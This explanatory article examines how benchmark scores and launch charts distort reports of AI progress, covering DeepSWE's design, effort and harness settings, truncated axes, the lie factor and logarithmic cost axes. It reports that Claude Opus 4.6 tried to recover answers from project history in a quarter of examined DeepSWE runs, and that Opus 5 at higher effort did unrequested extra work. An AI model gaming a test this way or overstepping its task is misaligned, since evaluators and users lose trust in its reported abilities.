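# How charts and statistics distort reports of AI capability progress, and how to correct for it

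## What a benchmark claim is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new model, it usually publishes a chart or table of benchmark scores with the new model beside its predecessor and its rivals. Researchers present new methods the same way. Journalists, investors and governments then treat the scores as evidence of how fast AI is improving. But a score depends on much more than the model, and whoever draws the chart also chooses where an axis starts, how it is spaced and which results to include. Any of these choices can make the same gain look larger or smaller.

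A typical benchmark claim is "model M scores 75% on DeepSWE." DeepSWE tests coding agents, which are language models that do programming jobs on their own by reading files, running commands and editing code. To understand the 75%, a reader needs to know the model version, the effort setting (how long the model reasons before answering), the harness (the software around the model during the test), the task set, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the cost, and who ran the test.

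### How DeepSWE works

The company Datacurve built DeepSWE from 113 programming tasks in 91 repositories (the stored code and history of software projects). One task asks the agent to add functions to an XML library for comparing, patching and merging documents. *MemTrace* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, lists 35 tasks in TypeScript, 34 each in Python and Go, and five each in JavaScript and Rust. So a DeepSWE score mostly measures performance in TypeScript, Python and Go.

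These are big jobs by the standards of such tests. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a study of how agents cope when users edit the code alongside them, puts the average reference solution in DeepSWE at 730 changed lines, against 13 in SWE-bench Verified, an older and much-cited benchmark. (Datacurve gives 668 lines for its own solutions.)

Datacurve had programmers write the tasks from scratch because older benchmarks take theirs from public fixes, which a model may have seen in training or an agent may find during the test. Shi (2026), an engineer at Datacurve, reported in the talk *DeepSWE* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answer from a project's history in 25% of the runs Datacurve examined, many of them from another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. This concern is common. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing flawed tests and leakage into training data (*Why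 we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

In Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the agent gets a short description of the job and works in an isolated environment without internet access. Under the current rules, version 1.1, a separate program then copies the agent's changes into a clean environment and runs tests the agent never saw. The tests check how the software behaves, so an agent's code can pass without resembling the reference solution.

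According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, each configuration (one model at one effort setting) goes through the full set four times. That makes 113 × 4 = 452 attempts, so a score of 75% means that 339 passed. The true denominator can be slightly smaller because Datacurve leaves out attempts that failed due to a provider's outage, but attempts where the agent runs out of time count as failures. Solving one more task in all four runs would add 0.9 points.

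### The parts of the claim

A model's name may not be enough to identify it. In October 2024, Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name as the old one. Conversely, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A score also depends on the model's effort setting. In a July 2026 test by Anthropic, listed on LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* page of published scores, one model scored 57.7% at low effort and 68.8% at maximum. That 11-point gap is larger than the gap between many rival models. Effort labels also have no common meaning. A Princeton group's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard defines low, medium and high for most reasoning models as budgets of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), while other testers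 use the developer's own definition of "high".

The harness supplies the prompts, tools, limits and stopping rules. Datacurve runs every model on its public DeepSWE leaderboard in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, but developers who run the benchmark themselves can use a different one. LLM Reference records that Moonshot tested its Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and that Alibaba's Qwen team ran its models in two harnesses and reported the higher result. In an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI judged that the harness matters as much to the score as the model's raw ability.

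One benchmark name can also cover several task sets. SWE-bench exists in versions of 2,294, 500, 480 and 300 tasks. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified* because the others don't work reliably on its machines. *SWE-Touch* used 25 selected DeepSWE tasks. Scores can also change when the tasks stay the same but the testing procedure changes. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 28% on the first version of the DeepSWE leaderboard and 37% on version 1.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67%. Comparing a new model's version 1.1 score with an old model's original score would mix progress with the effect of the new procedure.

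The headline number on DeepSWE is pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, averaged over the four runs. A score that allows several tries per task measures something else.

What a percentage score means depends on the scoring rule. DeepSWE marks each attempt pass or fail. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a rival coding benchmark, a solution's score is a weighted sum over a list of criteria, and it drops to zero if the solution misses an essential one. A model that scores 45.5% on FrontierCode has therefore not necessarily solved 45.5% of the tasks. Scoring rules can also have faults. Within days of DeepSWE's release in May 2026, June Kim ran each task's reference solution against that task's tests, and four of the 113 failed (*Auditing DeepSWE*, 2026). Kim left the cause open. If the tests were at fault and no correct solution could pass them, the highest reachable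 score at that time was 109 out of 113, or about 96%.

Cost is the part of a benchmark claim that charts most easily leave out, and it can change which model a reader prefers. On the June 20 leaderboard of DeepSWE (2026), Claude Fable 5 led with 70% at $21.63 per task, and GPT-5.5 had 67% at $7.23. The margins of error, four and six points, were both larger than the three-point gap, so a buyer who chose Claude Fable 5 would have paid about three times as much for a model that might not be better at the tasks.

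A benchmark score can depend on who ran the test, even when everyone is honest. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same questions 16 times and got 55%, give or take three points. Epoch attributed the difference to test settings but could not say which ones, because testers often do not publish their prompts.

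### Where claims appear, and who has an interest

Most people first see a benchmark score in a launch post, which a developer writes to win customers. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) is typical. Its table compares the company's new coding model with six others on four benchmarks, including DeepSWE, and its opening lines stress a result on FrontierCode, which Cognition owns. That is a clear conflict of interest, but seven weeks later Cognition published a harder version of FrontierCode, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last among the six models the company compared on both versions.

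A system card is a document in which the developer describes a model's abilities and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, covers biological and cyber risks and cites testing by the outside evaluator METR. A developer benefits from high coding scores, but a high score on a dangerous ability can oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release.

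Research papers usually claim that a new method beats an older one, which gives their authors a reason to want a weak baseline (the model or method used for comparison). Good papers disclose their choices. *MemTrace* names two tasks that its authors dropped from another benchmark because the tasks failed validation, and *SWE-Touch* keeps its 25 DeepSWE tasks separate from the main result.

Public leaderboards apply one procedure to every model, which removes many of these problems, but their owners still have interests of their own. Datacurve produces training data for coding models and, according to Shi, helps AI companies track their models on DeepSWE. A test that leading models still fail is good advertising for such data. However, Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page gives results for each task, so outsiders can check the totals.

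Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis do not build the models they test. Grants and donations provide most of Epoch AI's funding, and it also does some commissioned work. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts and settings in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. But Epoch AI takes its DeepSWE figures from Datacurve's leaderboard, so finding the same number in both places is not a second measurement.

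### Inference compute

Training is the computation that produces a model, and the developer does it before release. Inference compute is the computation used each time the model answers. A model generates its answer token by token, including any reasoning it writes out first, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of inference compute and the main thing users pay for.

Letting a model do more work on each task usually raises its score. The model can break a problem into steps, notice a mistake and try another route. An agent can read more of the code and test its work before submitting it. Cognition observed this in SWE-2, which took 53 steps per task at medium effort and 98 at maximum, with more of them going into planning, exploring and checking.

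The returns on extra spending shrink, however. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) gives scores for Claude Opus 5.5 at four effort settings on a benchmark of finance and law questions. Going from 13 to 26 cents per task raised the score from 52.1% to 54.2%. Doubling the spending again, to 52 cents, raised it to 55.4%. Noeri sells a competing product, and each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about one point, so the gain from one setting to the next is weak evidence by itself. But GPT-6.2 Sol's score on the same test also rose with each effort setting, from 37.0% at the lowest to 40.2% at the highest.

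A model that uses more tokens is not necessarily better than one that uses fewer. On the June DeepSWE leaderboard, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 37% and generated 276,000 tokens per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 67% with 46,000. The rule that more spending brings a higher score applies only to one model at different settings, and even then only roughly. On another of Noeri's tests, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 22.0% at both of its top two settings, although their prices differed.

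### Logarithmic axes

Each further gain in score tends to require multiplying the compute, so developers often plot scores against compute on a logarithmic axis, or log axis. The base-ten logarithm of a number is how many tens must be multiplied together to reach it. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. A log axis positions each point by its logarithm, so every tenfold increase covers the same distance.

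| Tokens per answer | Logarithm | Position on a log axis | Tokens added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0 cm | – |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3 cm | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 6 cm | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 9 cm | 900,000 |

The last three centimetres of the axis represent a hundred times as many added tokens as the first three. Each mark is ten times the one before, so the value halfway between two marks is about 3.2 times the lower mark, since 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly ten. The midpoint between 1,000 and 10,000 is therefore about 3,200, not 5,500.

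Google DeepMind (2026) used such an axis to chart its Gemini Deep Think model's performance on doctoral-level mathematics exercises. The score rises unevenly from zero to about 38% as inference compute grows. The axis makes the chart easier to read, because on an ordinary axis with the range in the table, everything up to 100,000 tokens would be squeezed into the leftmost tenth. But it also makes a steady climb look like steady progress from steady increases in compute, when each equal step to the right takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

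### Three kinds of distortion

Critics of AI charts tend to treat every misleading picture as the same offence. It helps to separate three cases, because the remedies differ.

A drawing error is a mismatch between a chart and its own numbers, such as a bar labelled 67 that is taller than a bar labelled 70. Anyone can find the error by comparing the bars with their labels, and nobody would defend it.

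Other charts are correct, but readers misread them. Examples include Google DeepMind's chart with a log axis and many bar charts whose vertical axis starts above zero, which the designer may have chosen to make small differences legible. Readers have to convert the scale themselves, but the chart gives them all the information they need to do so.

Selective reporting is harder to spot because the chart doesn't show what was left out. A developer might run ten benchmarks and publish only the six it won, or give its own model more attempts than the others got, and the chart would still match its numbers. Disclosure makes this much less misleading. The Qwen team reported the higher of two harness results but said so in a footnote, so readers can allow for it.

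Readers can rarely infer intent from a chart alone. In the methods note for *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google DeepMind explains that most of the rival models' scores come from their own developers, usually at the highest reasoning setting available. A company might publish a table that mixes test conditions because it wants to flatter its own model, or because it lacked the time to rerun everyone else's. A result that looks damning can also have an innocent cause. When Kim first ran DeepSWE's 113 reference solutions for an audit, all of them failed because a software component was missing from Kim's own machine.

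### The checks in order

The first two checks need only the chart. The later ones require footnotes, methods notes or other people's measurements.

1. Compare each bar with its printed number, and see where the vertical axis starts.
2. If the cost axis is logarithmic, convert distances into money.
3. Find the compute and the cost per task behind each score.
4. Find out how many attempts each score allowed.
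5. Find out who scored the rival models, and under what settings.
6. Ask which benchmarks, tasks and harness the developer chose, and what it left out.
7. Compare the gap between the models with the chance error in their scores.
8. On a chart of progress over time, check which models and dates make up the trend.

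## Check the bars and the vertical axis

Launch charts usually print each score above its bar, so a reader can check the bars against the numbers. On an ordinary bar chart, a higher score must have a taller bar, and equal differences in score must be equal differences in height. Both rules hold wherever the axis starts. Starting it at 60 instead of zero cuts the same length off every bar, which changes their proportions but not their order. If a bar with a lower score is taller than one with a higher score, a bar or a label is wrong.

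### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI made both kinds of mistake in August 2025, in the livestream that introduced GPT-5. One slide showed SWE-bench Verified scores of 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for OpenAI's earlier model o3, and 30.8% for the older GPT-4o. The data visualization site FlowingData pointed out that the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. The slide also showed a second, lower score for GPT-5, 52.8%, with a taller bar than o3's.

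The main printed score was right. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the same 74.9%. But the bars made GPT-5 look far ahead of every earlier model, when it led o3 by 5.8 points.

Another slide, about 25 minutes later, had the opposite fault. It showed how often the models were deceptive in coding tasks, where lower is better. The labels gave 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. A third of 47.4 is 15.8, so a viewer could have worked out that GPT-5's bar implied a deception rate of about 16%. OpenAI later corrected the figure to 16.5%.

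The bar on this slide was correct, but its label was wrong. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reported that the chart made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was. According to the correction, the label made the model look worse, because it showed triple the actual deception rate.

One slide had accurate numbers but wrong bars, and the other had wrong numbers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed human error by tired staff working late, which fits both slides. His explanation is plausible, because a company trying to flatter its model would be unlikely to overstate how often the model deceives people. OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post, but the recording of the livestream still had the originals when Futurism's *Off the Charts* covered the episode. The company also added a note that the SWE-bench scores came from 477 of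 the 500 tasks, which readers could not have learned by measuring the bars.

### Finding where the axis starts

A chart can follow both rules and still exaggerate if its axis is truncated, meaning that it does not start at zero. *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025), by the EvalEval Coalition, lists truncated axes among the common mistakes in launch charts. The coalition attributes them to the pressure on companies to show meaningful progress.

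Anthropic used such an axis for SWE-bench Verified when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The axis ran from 70 to 82, according to Kellogg (2025), who described the chart in *Bluesky Thread*. The table below shows how tall each bar would be in a plotting area 12 centimetres high, first on Anthropic's axis and then on one from 0 to 100.

| Model | Score | Height, axis 70–82 | Height, axis 0–100 |
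|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 10.9 cm | 9.7 cm |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | 7.9 cm | 9.3 cm |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 7.2 cm | 9.3 cm |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 6.3 cm | 9.2 cm |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 6.2 cm | 9.1 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 4.5 cm | 8.9 cm |

On Anthropic's axis, the bar for Opus 4.5 is 2.4 times as tall as the bar for Opus 4.1. On an axis that starts at zero, it is 1.09 times as tall, which matches the ratio of the scores.

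If a chart labels its bars but not its axis, two bars are enough to work out where the axis starts. Suppose the bars for 80.9 and 77.9 measure 10.9 and 7.9 centimetres. The bars differ by 3 points and 3 centimetres, so each point takes up one centimetre. The shorter bar therefore covers 7.9 points, and the axis starts at 77.9 − 7.9 = 70. A third bar, for 74.5, should then measure 4.5 centimetres. If it doesn't, the chart has a drawing error or its axis is not evenly spaced.

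### The lie factor

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for books on chart design, proposed measuring this kind of exaggeration with the lie factor, which is the percentage difference in the drawing divided by the percentage difference in the data. A factor of 1 means the drawing matches the data, a larger factor means it exaggerates the difference, and a smaller one means it shrinks the difference. The bars for 69.1 and 30.8 in OpenAI's chart had a lie factor of zero, because they were the same height even though the numbers differed by 124%.

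Here is the calculation for o3's 69.1% and GPT-5's 74.9%, drawn correctly on two different axes.

| Axis starts at | Height of lower bar | Height of higher bar | Difference drawn | Difference in data | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1 | 74.9 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1 |
| 60 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 64% | 8.4% | 7.6 |

For two bars there is a shortcut. The difference drawn is the gap divided by the height of the lower bar, and the difference in the data is the same gap divided by the lower score. The gap cancels out, which leaves

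lie factor = lower score ÷ (lower score − start of the axis).

For an axis that starts at 60, the lie factor is 69.1 ÷ 9.1 = 7.6. It rises steeply as the start of the axis approaches the lower score, to about 17 if the axis starts at 65 and about 63 if it starts at 68. In Anthropic's chart it was 9.9 for Opus 4.5 against its closest rival and 16.6 against Opus 4.1. Political charts can be worse. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart with a lie factor of about 38, in which a tax rate rises by 13% but the second bar is six times as tall as the first.

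The choice of models also affects how much a chart can exaggerate a gap. If the chart includes GPT-4o's 30.8%, the axis has to start below 30.8 for that bar to appear, and the formula then gives a lie factor of no more than 1.8 between o3 and GPT-5. Dropping the weakest model lets the designer start the axis higher and stretch the remaining gaps.

The top of the axis does not appear in the formula, but it also affects how high a score looks. Anthropic ended its axis at 82, just above the best score, so the bar for Opus 4.5 filled 91% of the available height. The model failed 19.1% of the tasks, but the chart left almost no space to show those failures. A reader who sees a bar close to the top of the frame should check whether the axis ends at 100.

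### Scale and emphasis in the Claude Opus 5 results

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, many of the charts in its announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, showed how performance changed with the model's effort setting. The one for FrontierCode, Cognition's coding benchmark, looked strange because Opus 5 did worse at higher effort. The blogger thezvi commented in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* that the chart's scale made the drop look more dramatic than it was.

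The decline occurred because Opus 5, at higher effort, did extra things that nobody had asked for, and the benchmark penalized it. According to thezvi, the curve looked normal with a correction for those penalties. In this case the scale made the new model look worse.

Highlighting can also distort a comparison even when every number is correct. Anthropic's results table for Opus 4.5 tinted the new model's whole column light red, including rows where it did not have the highest score. Opus 4.5 led in seven of the ten comparisons Kellogg transcribes, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 87.0% to Gemini 3 Pro's 91.9%. Opus 5 also had mixed results. *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's more expensive model, which it did not beat on the other five. The simplest defence is to ignore the colours and find the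 highest number in each row.

### What truncated axes do to readers

Experiments suggest that many people don't correct for a truncated axis, and that the picture influences even those who read the numbers accurately.

In 2015, Pandey and colleagues found that people rated the difference between bars as larger when the axis started above zero. Correll and colleagues tested more designs in three online experiments, with 40, 32 and 25 participants. Each participant saw dozens of simple charts whose axes started at 0, 25 or 50%, and rated the size or speed of the change on a five-point scale. The values changed by either 12.5% or 25%.

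In the first experiment, starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points. Line charts had the same effect as bar charts, although many design guides treat truncation as acceptable for lines. The second experiment tested charts with visual warnings, either a break in the axis and the bars or bars that faded out at the bottom. These warnings did not significantly reduce the ratings, but the result was borderline, so a small benefit is possible.

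The third experiment is the most informative because participants had to type in the values of the first and last bars before rating how severe the change was. Truncating the axis did not make them misjudge the numerical size of the change, but they still rated the same change as more severe when the axis started higher.

Warning people about truncated axes doesn't fully solve the problem either. Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, ran five studies and found that 83.5% of participants saw differences as larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after the researchers explained it. PhD students were also susceptible. Those in quantitative fields were slightly less so than those in the humanities, but only when neither group had been warned.

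Other evidence is less worrying. *Misleading graphs in context* tested line graphs accompanied by a story on a representative sample of the US population. Truncation changed people's estimates of percentages, mainly among those who were poor at reading graphs, but it did not change their judgements, which depended more on the story. The results may differ from earlier work partly because the chart type was different, though Correll and colleagues found no difference between lines and bars. This is only mildly reassuring for AI launches, because the developer usually writes the story as well.

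Readers can notice a truncated axis without correcting for it. In interviews for *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, many vocational students mentioned that an axis did not start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. Only a few compared the heights of the bars with the values. But people can recover from a misleading graph, according to research by Winnifred Wijnker described in Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022). Readers of a benchmark chart can correct for the axis by calculating the difference between the scores and using that number instead of the visual impression.

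### When truncation is reasonable

Starting every axis at zero would also cause problems. Correll and colleagues cite a *National Review* chart of global temperatures that started at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which flattened decades of warming into an almost level line. Zero on the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary, so including it did not help readers judge the size of the change.

Some AI scores have an arbitrary zero too. GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work, rates models on a scale like the one used for chess players, where only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Thezvi reports ratings of 1,861 for Opus 5 at its highest effort setting and 1,827 at the next one down. A bar chart of these two ratings is less useful than the win rate implied by their difference, wherever the chart's axis begins. On the usual chess scale, a 34-point lead means winning about 55% of head-to-head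 comparisons.

A percentage score has a meaningful zero, but small differences near the maximum can still matter. If a model improves from 98% to 99%, its bar on an axis that starts at zero grows only 1% taller, yet its errors fall by half. This can make a large practical difference when a job has many steps. If each of 100 steps must succeed, and failures are independent, a system that gets 98% of steps right finishes the job 13% of the time, while one that gets 99% right finishes it 37% of the time.

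Correll and colleagues therefore reject a simple division into honest and dishonest charts. They argue that no general rule can determine how important a difference should look, so designers must decide which differences matter for the chart's purpose. This is a good argument for making small gains visible but a weaker one for truncating bars, because other kinds of chart can show the same gains without drawing bars whose lengths are out of proportion to their values.

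### Error rates and dots

One alternative is to plot the error rate, which is 100% minus the score when every task is marked pass or fail. The axis can then start at zero while small improvements near the maximum score remain visible. The table shows how much the choice matters, and its last row compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of novel puzzles.

| Change in score | Relative increase in score | Relative fall in errors |
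|---|---|---|
| 98% to 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 69.1% to 74.9% | 8.4% | 19% |
| 13.6% to 37.6% | 176% | 28% |

Each row accurately describes one improvement in two ways, as a change in score and as a change in error rate. A bar chart of either, with its axis starting at zero, would have a lie factor of 1, so readers can't use the lie factor to decide which is the better measure. Error rates are usually more useful when models succeed most of the time and the remaining failures have serious consequences, while scores are more useful when models have only begun to solve the tasks.

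Some evaluators already report errors. Signal65, an industry analyst, found that Claude Fable 5.1 made 42% fewer weighted errors than Opus 5 on its business benchmark. When the documents did not contain the answer to a question, Fable 5.1 invented one 0.7% of the time and Opus 5 did so 7.6% of the time. If these results were charted as success rates of 99.3% and 92.4%, the bars would look similar, even though Opus 5's error rate is about eleven times Fable 5.1's.

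Error rates can mislead too. On a telecom test in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 table, the new model scored 98.2% and two others scored 98.0%. A developer could describe this as 10% fewer errors, although the 0.2-point gap may be due to chance. Faulty tasks can also distort error rates. June Kim's audit suggested that four of DeepSWE's 113 tasks might be impossible to pass. If so, even a perfect model would have an error rate of 3.5%, and a model that improved from 90% to 93% would have cut its total errors by 30% but its avoidable errors by about 46%.

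Another option is to replace the bars with dots. Cutting off the bottom of a bar changes the comparison because a bar represents a value by its length. Dots represent values by position, so the axis doesn't have to start at zero. *Introducing hat graphs* makes the same argument for a design that removes the body of the bar. It recommends an axis that covers about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the data are spread). The rule comes from psychology, where researchers commonly judge the size of an effect in standard deviations. AI researchers have no equivalent agreement about what counts as a large gain on a benchmark.

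Removing the bars may also keep some readers from taking an average for a maximum. When a bar shows an average, one in five people think its end marks the highest value in the data, according to research cited in *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics*. A DeepSWE score is an average of four runs, so some readers could mistake it for the score of the best run.

Using dots instead of bars doesn't remove the exaggeration by itself. The line charts in the experiments by Correll and colleagues also represented values by position, and truncation affected them as much as bars. A designer still has to choose a sensible range and label it clearly. For scores near the maximum, an axis from 90 to 100 makes the differences visible and shows how far each model is from a perfect score.

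## Convert a logarithmic cost axis into money

When a chart plots a score against cost or compute on a log axis, a straight line means that each further point multiplies the cost by a constant factor, so each point costs more dollars than the one before.

### The price of ten more points

A straight line on a chart with a log cost axis has the equation

S = a + b·log10(C)

where S is the score in percent and C is the cost per task in dollars. The number a is the score at a cost of $1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and b is the number of points gained each time the cost rises tenfold. Gaining ten more points means raising log10(C) by 10/b, so the cost goes up by a factor of

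10^(10/b).

You can calculate b, the score gain per tenfold increase in cost, from any two points on the line. If a system scores 30% at $1 per task and 50% at $10, b is 20 percentage points. Gaining another 10 percentage points then multiplies the cost by 10^(10/20), or about 3.2, raising it from $10 to about $32 per task. With a smaller b, the same gain would be much more expensive.

| Points per tenfold increase (b) | Ten more points multiply the cost by | Cost per task after 30 more points, starting from $1 |
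|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.8 | $5.60 |
| 20 | 3.2 | $32 |
| 10 | 10 | $1,000 |
| 5 | 100 | $1,000,000 |

The same arithmetic gives the cost for a dot between two marks. A dot 70% of the way from $1 to $10 represents 10^0.7 dollars, or about $5.

Real curves are straight only in the middle. A score can't pass 100%, so the line has to flatten eventually. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. According to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 88.0% at $0.67 per task on low effort and 91.5% at $0.91 on medium, which makes b about 26. Between high effort (92.0% at $1.04) and maximum (92.5% at $2.33), b is only 1.4. The half-point difference could easily be chance, but one would expect some flattening this close to 100%.

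Sometimes a higher score costs less. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the organization's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for a total of $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. This is probably because a model that understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves. The formula gives no sensible price for ten more points here, so it helps to check that the score rises with cost before using it.

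### The o1 chart

Charts of this kind became common after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) opened with two scatter plots of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students. One plotted accuracy against training compute and the other against inference compute. The dots rose fairly steadily in both, and OpenAI wrote in the caption that performance "smoothly improves" with both.

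Both compute axes were logarithmic, and neither had numbers. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, pointed this out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (January 2025).

Without numbers on the compute axis, nobody outside OpenAI could work out b. Suppose a line climbs 40 points from one side of a chart to the other. The chart would look the same whether the axis covered a hundredfold or a ten-thousandfold range of compute. With the hundredfold range, b is 20 and ten more points take 3.2 times the compute. With the ten-thousandfold range, b is 10 and ten more points take ten times the compute.

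OpenAI's text does allow a rough conversion. o1 solved 74% of the exam's problems with one attempt at each, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. It gained 19 points over three tenfold increases in attempts, so b, the gain per tenfold increase, is about 6.3 points, and gaining ten more points would take about 38 times the compute. This figure can't fill in the chart's missing numbers, because making more attempts differs from reasoning for longer and the exam had only 15 problems.

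### o3 on ARC-AGI

Three months later, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3, the successor to o1, on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that were not public. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model at two settings that differed in the number of attempts per puzzle. The results and current cost estimates below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

| | Cheaper setting | More expensive setting |
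|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The gain of 11.8 points took 170 times as many tokens. The base-10 logarithm of 170 is 2.23, so b is 11.8 ÷ 2.23, or about 5.3. At that rate, one more point raises the cost by about 55%, and ten more points multiply it by almost 80. With only two measurements, we can calculate the average price of the gain but not how the price changed between them. Over 100 puzzles, the more expensive setting cost an extra $453,000, or about $38,400 for each additional puzzle solved. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

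Most of the excitement was about the jump from o1, which scored no more than 32%. On ARC Prize's chart, the o3 dots were far above the o1 dots but also further right. Ord calculated that even the cheaper o3 setting used more than ten times the compute of o1's low setting, and the more expensive one used more than 1,000 times as much. ARC Prize had no results for the two models at the same cost, so a reader could not tell how much of the jump came from a better model and how much from spending more on each puzzle.

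The comparison was also flawed because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles and released no result for a version without that training. When the public o3 came out in April 2025, it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The December chart therefore showed performance that OpenAI's customers did not get four months later. The drop doesn't measure the effect of the special training, because the public o3 was a different model, adapted for chat, and customers could not buy as much inference compute for it.

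### How the cost estimate changed

OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so it had no official price. ARC Prize knew how many tokens the model had generated but had to guess the price per token, and has now used three different prices.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | about $3,000 |
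| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

At first, ARC Prize gave no cost for the more expensive setting. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figures for a separate run on 400 public puzzles. The run cost $6,677 at the cheaper setting, and the more expensive setting used about 172 times the compute. That is about $17 per puzzle at the cheaper setting and about $2,900 at the other, close to the $3,000 that Ord used.

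In March 2025, ARC Prize began using the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, to estimate the cost of running o3, and its estimates rose tenfold. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, considered o1-pro a closer match because of the amount of inference compute involved. Knoop also called the new price a proxy.

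Ord (2025) responded in April that people had promised the price would fall quickly, but it had instead risen tenfold. Ord also became less impressed with o3, because the revised chart showed it barely above the trend set by o1. Only a guess about the price per token had changed. A tenfold revision moves a dot one full step on a log axis, which was enough here to make a better trend look like the old one.

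In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which reversed most of the increase. Readers can check the new figures by multiplying tokens by price. For example, 57 million tokens at $80 per million come to $4,560. ARC Prize's table still gives $66,772 for the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles, ten times the original figure. This is probably a mistake, since that run's 111 million tokens would cost $8,880 at the new price.

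### Ord's argument

In an essay for Forethought, Ord argued that people were misreading charts with a log cost axis and so overestimating progress. A log vertical axis, like the one in charts of Moore's law, makes explosive growth look modest. A log horizontal axis does the opposite by making rapidly rising costs look manageable. Ord had seen many people get excited after misreading the o1 and o3 results, but this was his impression, and he did not measure how well people read such charts.

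Ord then asked whether o1's reasoning was any better than brute force. He compared it with results from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Bradley Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. On a log axis, their results also rose in nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%. This happens when problems vary widely in difficulty. If a model solves some problems once in ten attempts, some once in 100 and some once in 1,000, each tenfold increase in attempts lets it solve roughly one more group.

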